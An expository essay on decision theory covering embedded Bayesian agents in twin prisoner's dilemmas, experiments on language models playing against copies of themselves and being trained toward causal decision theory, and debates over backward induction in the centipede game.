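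Predicting one's own acts is therefore not enough to make them evidence about a copy. Self-AIXI, a variant of the idealised agent AIXI, is an example. AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and plans the best response, but it has no beliefs about its own policy. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues gave Self-AIXI beliefs about which policy it is following, separate from its beliefs about the environment. It uses them to forecast its later behaviour, then picks the best next act based on that forecast. Each choice is at least as good as the one forecast, and as the agent learns to predict these improvements, looking one step ahead comes closer to planning the whole future.

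Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that its own policy is among those it considers. The second is that its forecasts are not much less useful after an unusual act than after its usual ones. Meulemans and colleagues later found that the second assumption fails for the broadest class of hypotheses. In tests of practical approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two. But only percepts change Self-AIXI's beliefs about the environment, so if it decided to cooperate with a twin, it would learn about its own policy but not about the twin.

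### Learning that the other player is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues show how two embedded agents can come to cooperate without knowing at first that they are copies. The agents play the dilemma repeatedly, see each other's actions and care only about the payoff in the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy. Because they have the same beliefs and break ties in the same way, they always act alike.

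Let m be the probability that a policy picked at random from the agent's prior would have produced the acts so far. If the players are copies, the matching history has probability m. If they are unrelated, two policies have to produce it independently, so it has probability m². By Bayes' rule,

P(copy | history) = αm / [αm + (1 − α)m²] = α / [α + (1 − α)m]

Cooperating is better once the probability that the other player is a copy is above one half. Suppose this probability starts at α = 0.3, and m is 0.5 after one round of mutual defection and 0.25 after two. The probability rises to 0.46 after the first round and 0.63 after the second, so the agents defect in the first two rounds and cooperate from the third round onwards.

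If α is too low, the agents defect in every round, although they are copies and would both gain by cooperating. As long as both defect, m can't fall below the prior weight of policies that would go on defecting forever. If that weight is 0.1, α has to be above 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, for them to start cooperating.

Meulemans and colleagues justify a high α by Occam's razor, since describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different agents of similar complexity. This is a good reason to give a copy more weight than any particular unrelated opponent. But α depends on the combined weight of all unrelated opponents, many of which are also simple, and it is less clear how much weight copies should get relative to that total.

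### The grain of truth

The agents' forecasts are reliable only if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Let υ be the true universe, which includes the agent. The condition requires a positive constant c such that

ρ(h) ≥ c × υ(h)

for every history h. An agent meets it by giving the true universe some positive weight, however small. Its forecasts of all future acts and percepts then converge to the true probabilities, with probability one.

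This requirement is harder to meet than it seems, because the true universe contains a policy that the agent calculates from its own beliefs. If a designer adds that policy to the agent's list of hypotheses, the agent's beliefs change. Its best response may then change too, and the new policy may not be on the list. With two such agents, each must also account for changes in the other. The designer therefore needs a list that already contains the agents that use it. This is easy in the repeated dilemma, where the list can include "defect twice, then always cooperate". To cover all computable universes, Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and also construct their own alternative. Both approaches solve the logical problem of agents that contain models of each other, but for agents with far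 more computing power than any real one.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined what can happen without a grain of truth. Researchers had long assumed that AIXI could not work as an embedded agent, but Wyeth wrote that he could not find a solid formal proof. He and Hutter studied "joint AIXI", which uses one universal distribution to predict its actions and percepts jointly. It treats its actions as evidence, as embedded Bayesian agents do. However, it is harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers, so its hypotheses do not include its own behaviour.

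Their test environment returns the agent's act, 0 or 1, as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of acts, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero. AIXI would learn the rule with its usual beliefs about environments. The sequences are not computable, and Wyeth and Hutter chose them adversarially. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. They also found a partial remedy. The universal distribution leaves some probability unassigned in case the sequence stops. If we rescale it so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to one, it learns every deterministic environment, whatever the acts are. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance.

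### What the agents converge to

In the 1990s, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that decoupled Bayesian agents with a grain of truth come to play something close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game. Meulemans and colleagues prove a similar theorem for embedded agents, using a new kind of equilibrium. In an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium:

- each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs
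- each agent's forecast of the whole game differs from the true probabilities by at most ε.

The theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which players see each other's acts and know their own payoffs. Besides the grain of truth, it requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning each agent assigns positive probability to every possible history and act. Then for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in such an equilibrium for the rest of the game.

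The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the repeated dilemma, the copies that always defect because α is too low are also in equilibrium. If an agent's beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the others' policies, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's.

### Acts the agent is sure not to take

The slight uncertainty keeps the conditional probabilities defined only while the agent is still learning. Once the agent is certain that it will cooperate, defecting has probability zero, and the probability that the other player defects given that the agent does is again 0/0. Meulemans and colleagues deal with this using a "conditional completion". They take a sequence of beliefs that each give every act a positive probability and that approach the agent's actual belief, then define the conditional probability given the untaken act as the limit of its values along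 the sequence.

For the twins, let both defect with probability ε and let each of the two mismatches have the much smaller probability ε². Both cooperate the rest of the time. Then

P(other defects | agent defects) = ε / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (1 + ε)

which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Defecting is therefore worth 0 and cooperating 1, so mutual cooperation is an exact subjective embedded equilibrium. (Meulemans and colleagues give the mismatches no probability at all, which leads to the same limit.)

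Now suppose instead that the agent defects alone with probability ε and both players defect with probability ε². As ε goes to zero, it again becomes certain that both cooperate. But this time the other player almost certainly cooperates when the agent defects, so defecting is worth 2 and mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. The two series represent the two sides of the dispute about twins. Bayesian updating on what happens can't decide between them, because both give the same predictions in the limit.

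In the repeated game, the agents' priors determine the choice of series. An agent never becomes certain that the other is a copy, because an unrelated player might happen to behave in the same way forever. Suppose α is 0.3 and, among unrelated players, policies that would follow the agents' actual path forever have a prior weight of 0.1. The probability of a copy then approaches 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81. If the agent defected, the other would still cooperate with probability of about 0.19, so defecting is worth about 0.38, while cooperating is worth 1. With a lower α, defecting would be worth more after the same history.

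Meulemans and colleagues' second concept, the embedded equilibrium, replaces private beliefs about untaken acts with shared ones. All agents know the actual policies and use the same probability distribution q over the allowed universes. This distribution might reflect genetic kinship or a designer's decision to train an agent against itself. Conditional probabilities come from the true universe for acts the agent might take, and from q for acts it never takes. An agent that considers an act it never takes infers that it would be living in a different universe, much as Jessica Taylor's robot would have found different code.

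Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium if q gives mismatched choices negligible probability. Every Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, is also an embedded equilibrium for a suitable q. Agents that start with identical beliefs end up behaving almost as they would in some embedded equilibrium. Embedded equilibrium is an objective standard once everyone accepts q, but a causal theorist would choose a q in which the other player's policy stays the same when the agent's own policy changes, and Meulemans and colleagues' definition allows this.

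Beliefs about untaken acts matter even more when agents have to learn their rewards and can't see everything. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be disastrous, and so never depart from it and never find out whether the belief is true. Subjective Nash equilibria, in which decoupled agents respond to their own beliefs, have the same defect.

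In this broader setting, decoupled agents can also cooperate with their twins. Meulemans and colleagues give an example in which each agent believes that its environment may copy its act. Under the same condition on α as before, each agent cooperates because it thinks this will cause the other to cooperate. This causal belief is false, but the agent never observes anything that contradicts it. The embedded agent also cooperates, but it has a better reason because it doesn't rely on this false belief.

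Meulemans and colleagues suggest using exploration to correct false beliefs about actions an agent doesn't take. Against a copy, exploration could also create false beliefs, as it did for the job applicant who came to believe that stealing is worthwhile. A twin that defects at random while the other cooperates gets 2, but if both adopted defection as their policy, each would get 0.

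## Language models that play against copies of themselves

Anyone can now set up the twin dilemma by running one language model twice. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, draws each word of its answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the model's numerical weights. Two instances with the same weights and prompt therefore have the same probability of cooperating, but one may cooperate while the other defects. In August 2026, one group of researchers told models how similar the other player was and recorded the models' choices. Another group trained a model by grading its answers to the dilemma against each other.

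### Telling a model how similar the other player is

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the prisoner's dilemma and asked each to maximise its own points. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, meaning that the two reason and reach conclusions in similar ways when facing the same strategic problem. X ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and they sampled each decision ten times. Their payoffs were all 1 higher than those in the last section's table. The figures below subtract 1, which doesn't affect any comparison.

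When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, a 2024 model, defected essentially every time. Six of the models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) all defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and cooperated at 100%.

The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. GPT-4o chose roughly at random, cooperating slightly more as the score rose. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% at 80% similarity, then fell back to 0% at higher scores. With ten samples, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, too small to explain that fall. Kundu and colleagues chose fairly cheap models and mostly ran them at a low reasoning setting, so stronger models may behave differently.

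### When the other player follows a deviation

To describe this behaviour, Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium. Suppose both players use the same strategy s, and one considers switching to s′. In a Nash equilibrium, that player assumes the other will keep to s. In a similarity equilibrium, it assumes that the other will also switch with probability b, and will otherwise keep to s. The shared strategy is an equilibrium if no switch would pay on this assumption:

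u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b s′ + (1 − b) s)

The first argument of u is the player's own strategy and the second is the other player's. When b is 0, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players always switch together, so they must be using the best strategy they could share.

In the dilemma, mutual defection pays 0. A player who switches to cooperating expects

b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1

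which is more than 0 when b is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation pays 1, and a player who switches to defecting expects

b × 0 + (1 − b) × 2 = 2 − 2b

which is more than 1 when b is below 1/2. So defection is the only equilibrium below 1/2 and cooperation is the only one above it.

The last section put the threshold at 3/4, but that figure was for r, the probability that the two acts match. Two unrelated players who each toss a coin match half the time, so r is 1/2 even though neither act is evidence about the other. By contrast, b measures how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if the agent does. If the acts match with probability r whichever act the agent chooses, this difference is r − (1 − r), so

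b = 2r − 1

and r = 3/4 corresponds to b = 1/2. The two thresholds therefore describe the same degree of dependence.

The formula also predicts what happens when the payoffs change. A player gives up 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if the other player cooperates, so the threshold is 1/2. Kundu and colleagues raised the gain from the other player's cooperation to 5 and then to 10, which lowers the threshold to 1/5 and 1/10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost always once the similarity score reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold unchanged, and it didn't qualitatively change the models' choices.

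The prediction was less successful in a three-player game where each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool. The threshold is again 1/2, but only Gemini contributed at high rates, starting at 60% similarity. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity, both of the other players would follow only a quarter of the time. That may explain the low contribution rates, but it doesn't change the threshold, because the payoff depends on how many others contribute on average.

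Some games have no similarity equilibrium for values of b between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept mainly as a description of what models do. They accept that a causal theorist who sees similarity as mere correlation would defect at every score.

### What the models wrote

Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning that the models wrote before choosing. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration at every similarity level, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose and appeared in up to 96% of a model's answers. If the written reasoning reflects what led to the choices, the models that cooperated did so because they expected to gain.

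Individual answers differed in how they used the similarity score. At 40% similarity, Qwen calculated its payoffs as if the other player would copy its choice with probability 0.4 and otherwise defect. Cooperating was then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 and defecting 0, so it defected. This treats the score as b. At 80%, one of Claude's answers gave cooperating a value of 0.6 and defecting 0.4, which are the values we get if we treat the score as r, so that a player who doesn't match does the opposite.

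The interpretation matters most at scores between 50% and 75%. At 60%, an agent that treats the score as b values cooperating at 0.2 and defecting at 0, so it cooperates. An agent that treats it as r also values cooperating at 0.2 but values defecting at 0.8, so it defects. Kundu and colleagues found that models usually assumed, as Qwen did, that a player who didn't match would choose independently. But a switch between 60% and 80% doesn't by itself show which calculation a model is using.

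At 100% similarity, Claude used the same information in another way. It reasoned that defecting is better whatever the other player does, that the other player would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same argument. A follower of CDT who knows her own rule reasons this way, and learning that the other player is a copy only makes her more certain that it will defect. This may be why Claude stopped cooperating at the highest similarity scores, though Kundu and colleagues don't establish the cause.

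### Scores that are pure noise

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about how the other player will choose. To test whether models check this, Kundu and colleagues told them where the score came from. Some sources were relevant, such as answers to Newcomb-like problems or earlier play in the dilemma itself. In two control conditions, the score compared sequences of coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to the two agents.

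Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the scores came from these random sequences. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated such scores as noise, yet they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. Under both CDT and EDT, matching coin tosses are no reason to cooperate, so neither theory, applied correctly, can explain the responses to noise. In another test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

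The wording of the prompt also affected the models' choices. When Kundu and colleagues described the players as 20% different instead of 80% similar, Gemma defected, and it cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Claude defected at every level of difference. These results make it harder to treat cooperation at a high similarity score as a sign that a model has adopted EDT, even though the same models often adjust sensibly to the payoffs.

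The models also tended to overrate their similarity to other models. Kundu and colleagues compared models' answers to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions, and found little agreement. When they gave pairs of models a similarity score based on this comparison, the models nearly always defected and earned an average of 0.02. They then showed each model the other's answers and reasoning and asked it to rate their similarity. These ratings were much higher, and the average payoff when models used them was 0.62. An outside analyst who looked only at payoffs would prefer the models' own ratings, whether or not they were accurate.

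Meulemans and colleagues have since applied their theory of embedded agents to language models that infer similarity from past play. According to Kundu and colleagues, the models in that 2026 study see either the full history of their games with each other or records of how both played against the same third parties. This setup is closer to that of the Bayesian agents in the last section, which became more confident that they were copies as their choices kept matching. A model that sees a full history can also use it to predict the other player directly, so its cooperation need not depend on similarity. Kundu and colleagues avoided that problem by showing their models only a score.

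### Training Kimi on its own answers

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports the second experiment. RL stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to give answers like those that earned high grades. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the twin dilemma for Kimi K2.6. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to keep the standard price or cut it. Kimi plays one stallholder, and a copy of Kimi reading the same instructions plays the other.

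Kimi answered each version 16 times per training step. The researchers graded each answer by the average payoff it would earn against the other 15, using the payoffs in the last section's table. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, while a defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors:

cooperator: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ −0.07

defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07

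The average grade is 0.5. Training reinforces each answer according to how far its grade is above or below this average, so it makes defection more likely. The same happens in any mixed group, because defectors always score 17/15, or about 1.13, more than cooperators. Yet the average grade equals the proportion of cooperators, so it falls as defection spreads, from 1 if every answer cooperates to 0 if every answer defects. In a unanimous group, every answer gets the average grade, so there is nothing to reinforce.

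After 70 steps, the researchers asked Kimi which decision theory is correct. It was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT as before training, based on 1,000 samples. They also tested Kimi on DTBench, a benchmark by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues that includes 130 questions about a model's attitudes to Newcomb-like problems. Kimi's answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports on 24 questions, and changed the other way on 2.

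The training rewarded only choices in particular games, so this is evidence that training on choices can also change a model's stated views about decision theory. But the researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that developers would train released models on games that mirror the twin dilemma so directly. In more varied training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker, and developers might easily override it by training for the attitudes they want. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

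### What the grader measures

The grader scores Kimi from outside, but one answer at a time, holding the other 15 fixed. This is in effect what the analyst in the last section does when replacing one twin instead of both, so the grader rates individual acts rather than the policy that produces all 16 answers.

One commenter on the experiment argued that a training method must be badly broken if it makes average reward fall. Others replied that standard reinforcement learning does this when copies of a model play each other. The trained model would do better than the original against any fixed opponent, but it does worse against a copy of itself than the original did against its own copy, because the opponent has changed too.

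Another commenter showed that the same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem. Let p be the model's probability of one-boxing, and let each answer earn 10p, minus 1 if that answer one-boxes. All the answers in a group come from the same weights, so they share p. An answer that two-boxes therefore earns 1 more than an answer that one-boxes, and training pushes p down, even though a model that always one-boxes earns 9 and one that always two-boxes earns 0.

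The grader can treat the acts as independent because p is already fixed when it compares them. The model may be in a different position if it doesn't know its own p. Suppose it thinks that its probability of cooperating in the twin dilemma is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If it finds itself cooperating, 0.9 becomes much more likely, and the probability that its copy cooperates is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

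If the model finds itself defecting, the probability that its copy cooperates is 0.18. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 0.64 and defecting 0.36, so the model should cooperate. But if it knows that p is 0.9, its act gives it no further evidence about its copy. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 and defecting 1.8, so EDT also recommends defecting. One commenter compared this to the tickle defence, in which self-knowledge removes the evidence that an act would otherwise provide.

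Other ways of grading would reward cooperation. If both players receive their combined payoff, cooperating adds 1 to it whatever the other player does, so training favours cooperation. Developers could also make small random changes to a model's weights, let each changed version play against copies of itself, and keep the versions that score best. Changing a version's weights changes both players, so this method rates policies and favours versions that cooperate.

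A commenter who generally prefers FDT thought that it, too, probably recommends defecting in the Kimi experiment. The comment gives no argument, but the grading rule suggests one. Training changes the model according to the gap between each answer's grade and the group's average, and these gaps always add up to zero. If all 16 answers cooperate, every gap is zero, just as when all 16 defect, so an agent that wanted its answers reinforced would gain nothing from universal cooperation. But if one answer defected while the other 15 cooperated, it would score 2 against an average of 0.94 and be reinforced.

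An agent that cared only about the points described in the prompt would still have FDT's usual reason to cooperate with a copy. So a model that defects during training might follow CDT, or it might follow FDT and aim at something other than those points. The commenter still wasn't surprised by the shift in Kimi's opinions, because CDT offers the simpler argument for defecting and people associate it with defection.

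### Stated attitudes and behaviour

Kimi's stated views also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 after. But when they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered no every time, before and after training. Its reasoning suggested that mentioning the forum led it to reconstruct the case for cooperating.

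DTBench also tests capability, meaning whether a model can work out what EDT and CDT recommend. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tend to have attitudes more favourable to EDT. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic found the same pattern in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic now runs decision theory evaluations regularly, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes one.

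A model that favours EDT over CDT on this benchmark doesn't necessarily prefer EDT to FDT. Emery Cooper, who helped create DTBench, examined 17 attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them, so following FDT can't explain those disagreements. Only 2 of the 17 were questions on which FDT and an updateless form of EDT differ from ordinary EDT. In one of the 13, modelled on the smoking lesion, Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend smoking.

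Cooper left out another 16 responses because the questions also measured something else. In one question, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more like a follower of CDT than of EDT, and Opus had to decide whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus answered no, which the benchmark counts as the CDT answer. But someone who prefers EDT could also think that the assistant has no duty to warn the programmer.

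When asked directly, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 answers, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*. These answers don't show whether the models would cooperate with a copy. The nearest evidence from Kundu and colleagues is that two smaller models from the same companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both defected at 100% similarity in the basic experiment. Kimi K2.6 is the only model in both experiments. Before the training, it cooperated at high similarity, and when it rejected CDT it mostly favoured FDT or updateless decision theory. Its choices were consistent with those views, but equally consistent with EDT.

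If reinforcement learning among copies favours CDT, it is puzzling that more capable models increasingly reject it. A commenter who had helped develop DTBench took this as evidence that AI companies aren't yet doing much of this kind of training. Another suggested that models might be learning to act on CDT while endorsing something else, and called for a benchmark of behaviour, but predicted that the strongest models would make FDT-like choices, in line with what they say. To test that prediction, researchers would have to give the same models both the attitude questions and real choices, and tell them clearly what to maximise.

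## Other maximisers: population estimates and the centipede game

A model that plays against its own copy knows a great deal about the other player. Agents usually deal with strangers, and they can infer less about strangers from what they know about themselves. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* notes that self-knowledge can still affect an agent's estimate of how many other maximisers there are. Leong gave no worked example, so the numbers in the next few paragraphs are only illustrative.

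### Counting oneself

Suppose a woman has no idea what share s of people are maximisers and considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her expected share is 1/2. She then takes into account that she is a maximiser herself. If she treats herself as one random draw from the population, that fact is twice as likely when the share is 0.8 as when it is 0.4. Bayes' rule therefore weights each share in proportion to s. The new probability density is 2s, and the expected share is

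∫₀¹ s × 2s ds = 2/3

A stranger now proposes a joint project. Joining costs her 6 and returns 10 if the stranger is a maximiser who also joins. Otherwise it returns nothing. If every maximiser joins, the project is worth

before counting herself: 10 × 1/2 − 6 = −1

after counting herself: 10 × 2/3 − 6 ≈ 0.67

Knowing her own decision rule has changed which act is best, although the stranger is not her copy and nobody has predicted her choice.

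This result holds only if she was drawn at random. If the organisers had instead looked for a maximiser and picked her, they would have found one whether maximisers were common or rare, so she would learn nothing about the share from being one. Her estimate would stay at 1/2 and she should decline. Even if she was drawn at random, she is only one observation. If she had already met 100 people and found that 50 were maximisers, counting herself would raise her estimate from 0.5 to only about 0.505.

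The result also requires other maximisers to join. With an expected share of 2/3, the project is worth joining only if more than 90% of them do. Each of them faces the same question. If they all expect the others to join, joining is best for each, but if they all expect the others to stay out, joining is worth −6 and they should all stay out. Knowing that someone maximises expected utility doesn't tell her whether that person expects the others to join.

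An outside analyst's score for the policy "maximisers join" depends on how she weights the possible cases. If she averages the maximisers' payoffs within each possible population and weights the populations equally, the policy scores −1. If she weights every maximiser equally, populations with more maximisers count for more and the policy scores 0.67. She faced a similar choice with the absent-minded driver, between counting journeys and counting arrivals at a junction.

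### Stopping at the first move

Game theorists often assume that every player is a maximiser and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, shows how much this assumption can imply. In the version that McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, gave to students, two piles of money lie on a table. Ann and Bob take turns either to take the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pile for the other player, or to pass, which doubles both piles. With four moves, the payoffs are:

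| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end:

1. At move 4, Bob gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so he takes.
2. At move 3, Ann gets $1.60 by taking. If she passes, Bob will take and leave her $0.80, so she takes.
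3. At move 2, Bob gets $0.80 by taking and $0.40 by passing, so he takes.
4. At move 1, Ann gets $0.40 by taking and $0.20 by passing, so she takes.

The game ends at the first move with 50 cents paid out, although the players could have shared $8. Each step back from the last move requires more knowledge. Bob takes at move 4 because he is rational, and Ann takes at move 3 because she knows that he is rational. Bob takes at move 2 because he knows that she knows he is rational, and Ann takes at move 1 because she knows that he knows that she knows he is rational.

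### What Bob should think if Ann passes

Step 3 concerns what Bob would do at move 2. But he moves there only if Ann has passed, and by the argument's conclusion, a maximiser in her position never passes. If Bob reaches move 2, he has evidence against the assumption behind the argument's predictions about the rest of the game.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and the economist Philip Reny used this to argue that the players can know too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that backward induction works with the limited knowledge just listed, but fails if Bob also knows everything Ann knows. He can then work out that she will take at once. If she passes, he can't keep believing both that she is rational and that she knows what he thought she knew. Reny concluded that rationality can remain common knowledge throughout play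 only in trivial games, where backward induction passes through every possible move.

Binmore had argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily go back to backward induction after someone departed from it. Suppose Bob sees Ann pass and suspects that she passes out of habit. If p is his probability that she will pass again at move 3, passing now is worth

0.40 × (1 − p) + 3.20 × p

because he can take the $3.20 at move 4. This is more than $0.80 when p is above 1/7. So a modest suspicion is enough to make him pass. If Ann foresees this, she can pass at move 1 and take $1.60 at move 3, so her pass may have been rational after all.

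Bob has other possible explanations. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) points out that he might doubt Ann's rationality, doubt that she believes he is rational, or have a doubt further up the chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs. Any of these doubts could end the common belief in rationality.

Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, raised the problem for a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, where backward induction makes both players defect every time. They argued that players who start with a common belief in rationality can't assume it would survive whatever they do. So a player can't simply predict that if she cooperated, the other player would defect from then on. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* replies that it is enough for the players not to believe that they will be irrational later. On this account,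 a decision justifies a presumption about how someone will behave, which others can withdraw if they find a reason to. The reply can explain why two rational players would initially decide to defect throughout, but it is less helpful after a surprising move, which may be a reason to withdraw the presumption.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1995 Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward induction outcome in finite games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) shows that having no relevant ties is enough for this result to hold. A game has no relevant ties if a player choosing between two branches never gets the same payoff from an outcome on one as from an outcome on the other.

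Aumann calls a player irrational at a move if the player knows of another strategy that would give him a higher payoff from that point on. Aumann's theorem requires players to be rational at every move, including those they know the game will not reach, a condition he calls substantive rationality. Material rationality requires them to be rational only at moves the game does reach.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that the weaker requirement is enough to make Ann take at once in the centipede game. Suppose it is common knowledge at the start that the players will choose rationally wherever they actually move. If the latest move that play could reach under this assumption were move 3, Bob would have to pass at move 2 knowing that Ann would take at move 3, since the game could not go further. He would get $0.40 when he could have had $0.80, which is irrational and contradicts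 the assumption. The same reasoning rules out moves 4 and 2 as the latest move, so Ann must take at move 1.

This proof makes no claim about what Bob would do after an impossible pass. It shows that no consistent description of the game contains both the common knowledge and the pass, which makes Ann's choice trivial in Leong's sense, like that of an agent who faces a perfect predictor and can see the million. Aumann thinks the objection to ordinary backward induction is unsound, but he presents the 1998 proof as a way to avoid the issue. The proof gives Ann no way to compare what she earned with what she would have earned by passing.

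In his proof, Aumann judges whether players are rational by what they know when they move. The theorem can fail if we judge them by what they know at the start. Aumann gives a three-move example in which Bob doesn't know at the start whether Ann will take at once, or pass and then take at her next move. In the first case, she would have passed at her later move if the game had reached it, so at the start Bob can't be sure that taking at his own move would pay more than passing. Once Ann has passed, he knows that she will take next, so passing is a mistake. But if we judge him by what he knew at the start, both players can pass even though their rationality is common knowledge.

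It also requires knowledge, which can't be false, rather than just belief with probability one. *The Power of Paradox* (Brandenburger 2001) gives an example where belief isn't enough. If Bob is certain that Ann will take at once, he expects $0.10 whether he plans to take or pass at move 2, so he may plan to pass. Ann can think him rational, expect him to pass and therefore pass herself. Yet she can see that if she passed, Bob would no longer hold the belief that made him indifferent.

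Brandenburger solves this by giving each player a ranked list of beliefs. Bob's first belief is that Ann will take, and his second covers the case where she doesn't. If two plans do equally well under the first belief, Bob chooses the one that does better under the second. With these beliefs, common belief in rationality again implies that Ann takes at once. The ranking serves the same purpose as the conditional completion for twins, which supplied probabilities for acts an agent was certain not to take.

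### Stalnaker's reply

At a round table in 1998, Aumann said that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward induction solution. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker then said that it does not. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* explains how they could both be right even though they seemed to use the same definitions.

Halpern's example is a different game, in which Ann and Bob always receive equal payoffs. Ann can stop at once, giving them 2 each. If she continues, Bob can stop, giving them 1 each. If he continues, Ann can either stop, giving them 0 each, or continue, giving them 3 each. The backward induction solution is for both to continue every time.

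Suppose Ann stops at once and both players know each other's full strategies. Bob's strategy is to stop if he gets to move, and Ann's is to continue if she gets a second move. Is Bob rational at his move, which the game never reaches?

Aumann judges Bob by what he actually knows. Bob knows that Ann would continue at her second move, so continuing would get him 3 and stopping would get him 1. By this standard he is irrational, so the players do not have common knowledge of substantive rationality.

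Stalnaker asks what Bob would know if Ann had continued. Her surprising move might leave him unsure what she would do next. Stopping would then guarantee him 1, while continuing could get him either 0 or 3. He would not know that continuing was better, so stopping would not be irrational. Ann knows that he would stop, so she is right to stop first and get 2 instead of 1. Both players are rational at every move, and this is common knowledge, but they don't follow backward induction.

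Halpern traces the disagreement between Aumann and Stalnaker to the counterfactual "if the player were to reach this move, the player would be rational there". Aumann judges every move by the players' actual knowledge. Stalnaker uses a selection function to pick the situation that would hold if play reached an unreached move, and judges the move by what the players would know in that situation. Everyone's strategy from that move on must stay the same, but what the players know about one another's strategies can change. Halpern recovers Aumann's theorem by adding the condition that a surprise never makes a player consider possible any later behaviour that he had ruled out.

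Whether that condition is reasonable depends on how a player explains the surprise. He could treat every move as the start of a new game and continue to expect rational play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is acceptable after one unexpected move but less so when such moves are frequent or systematic. He could also decide that the move was unintentional. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, model this possibility by separating what players plan from what they do.

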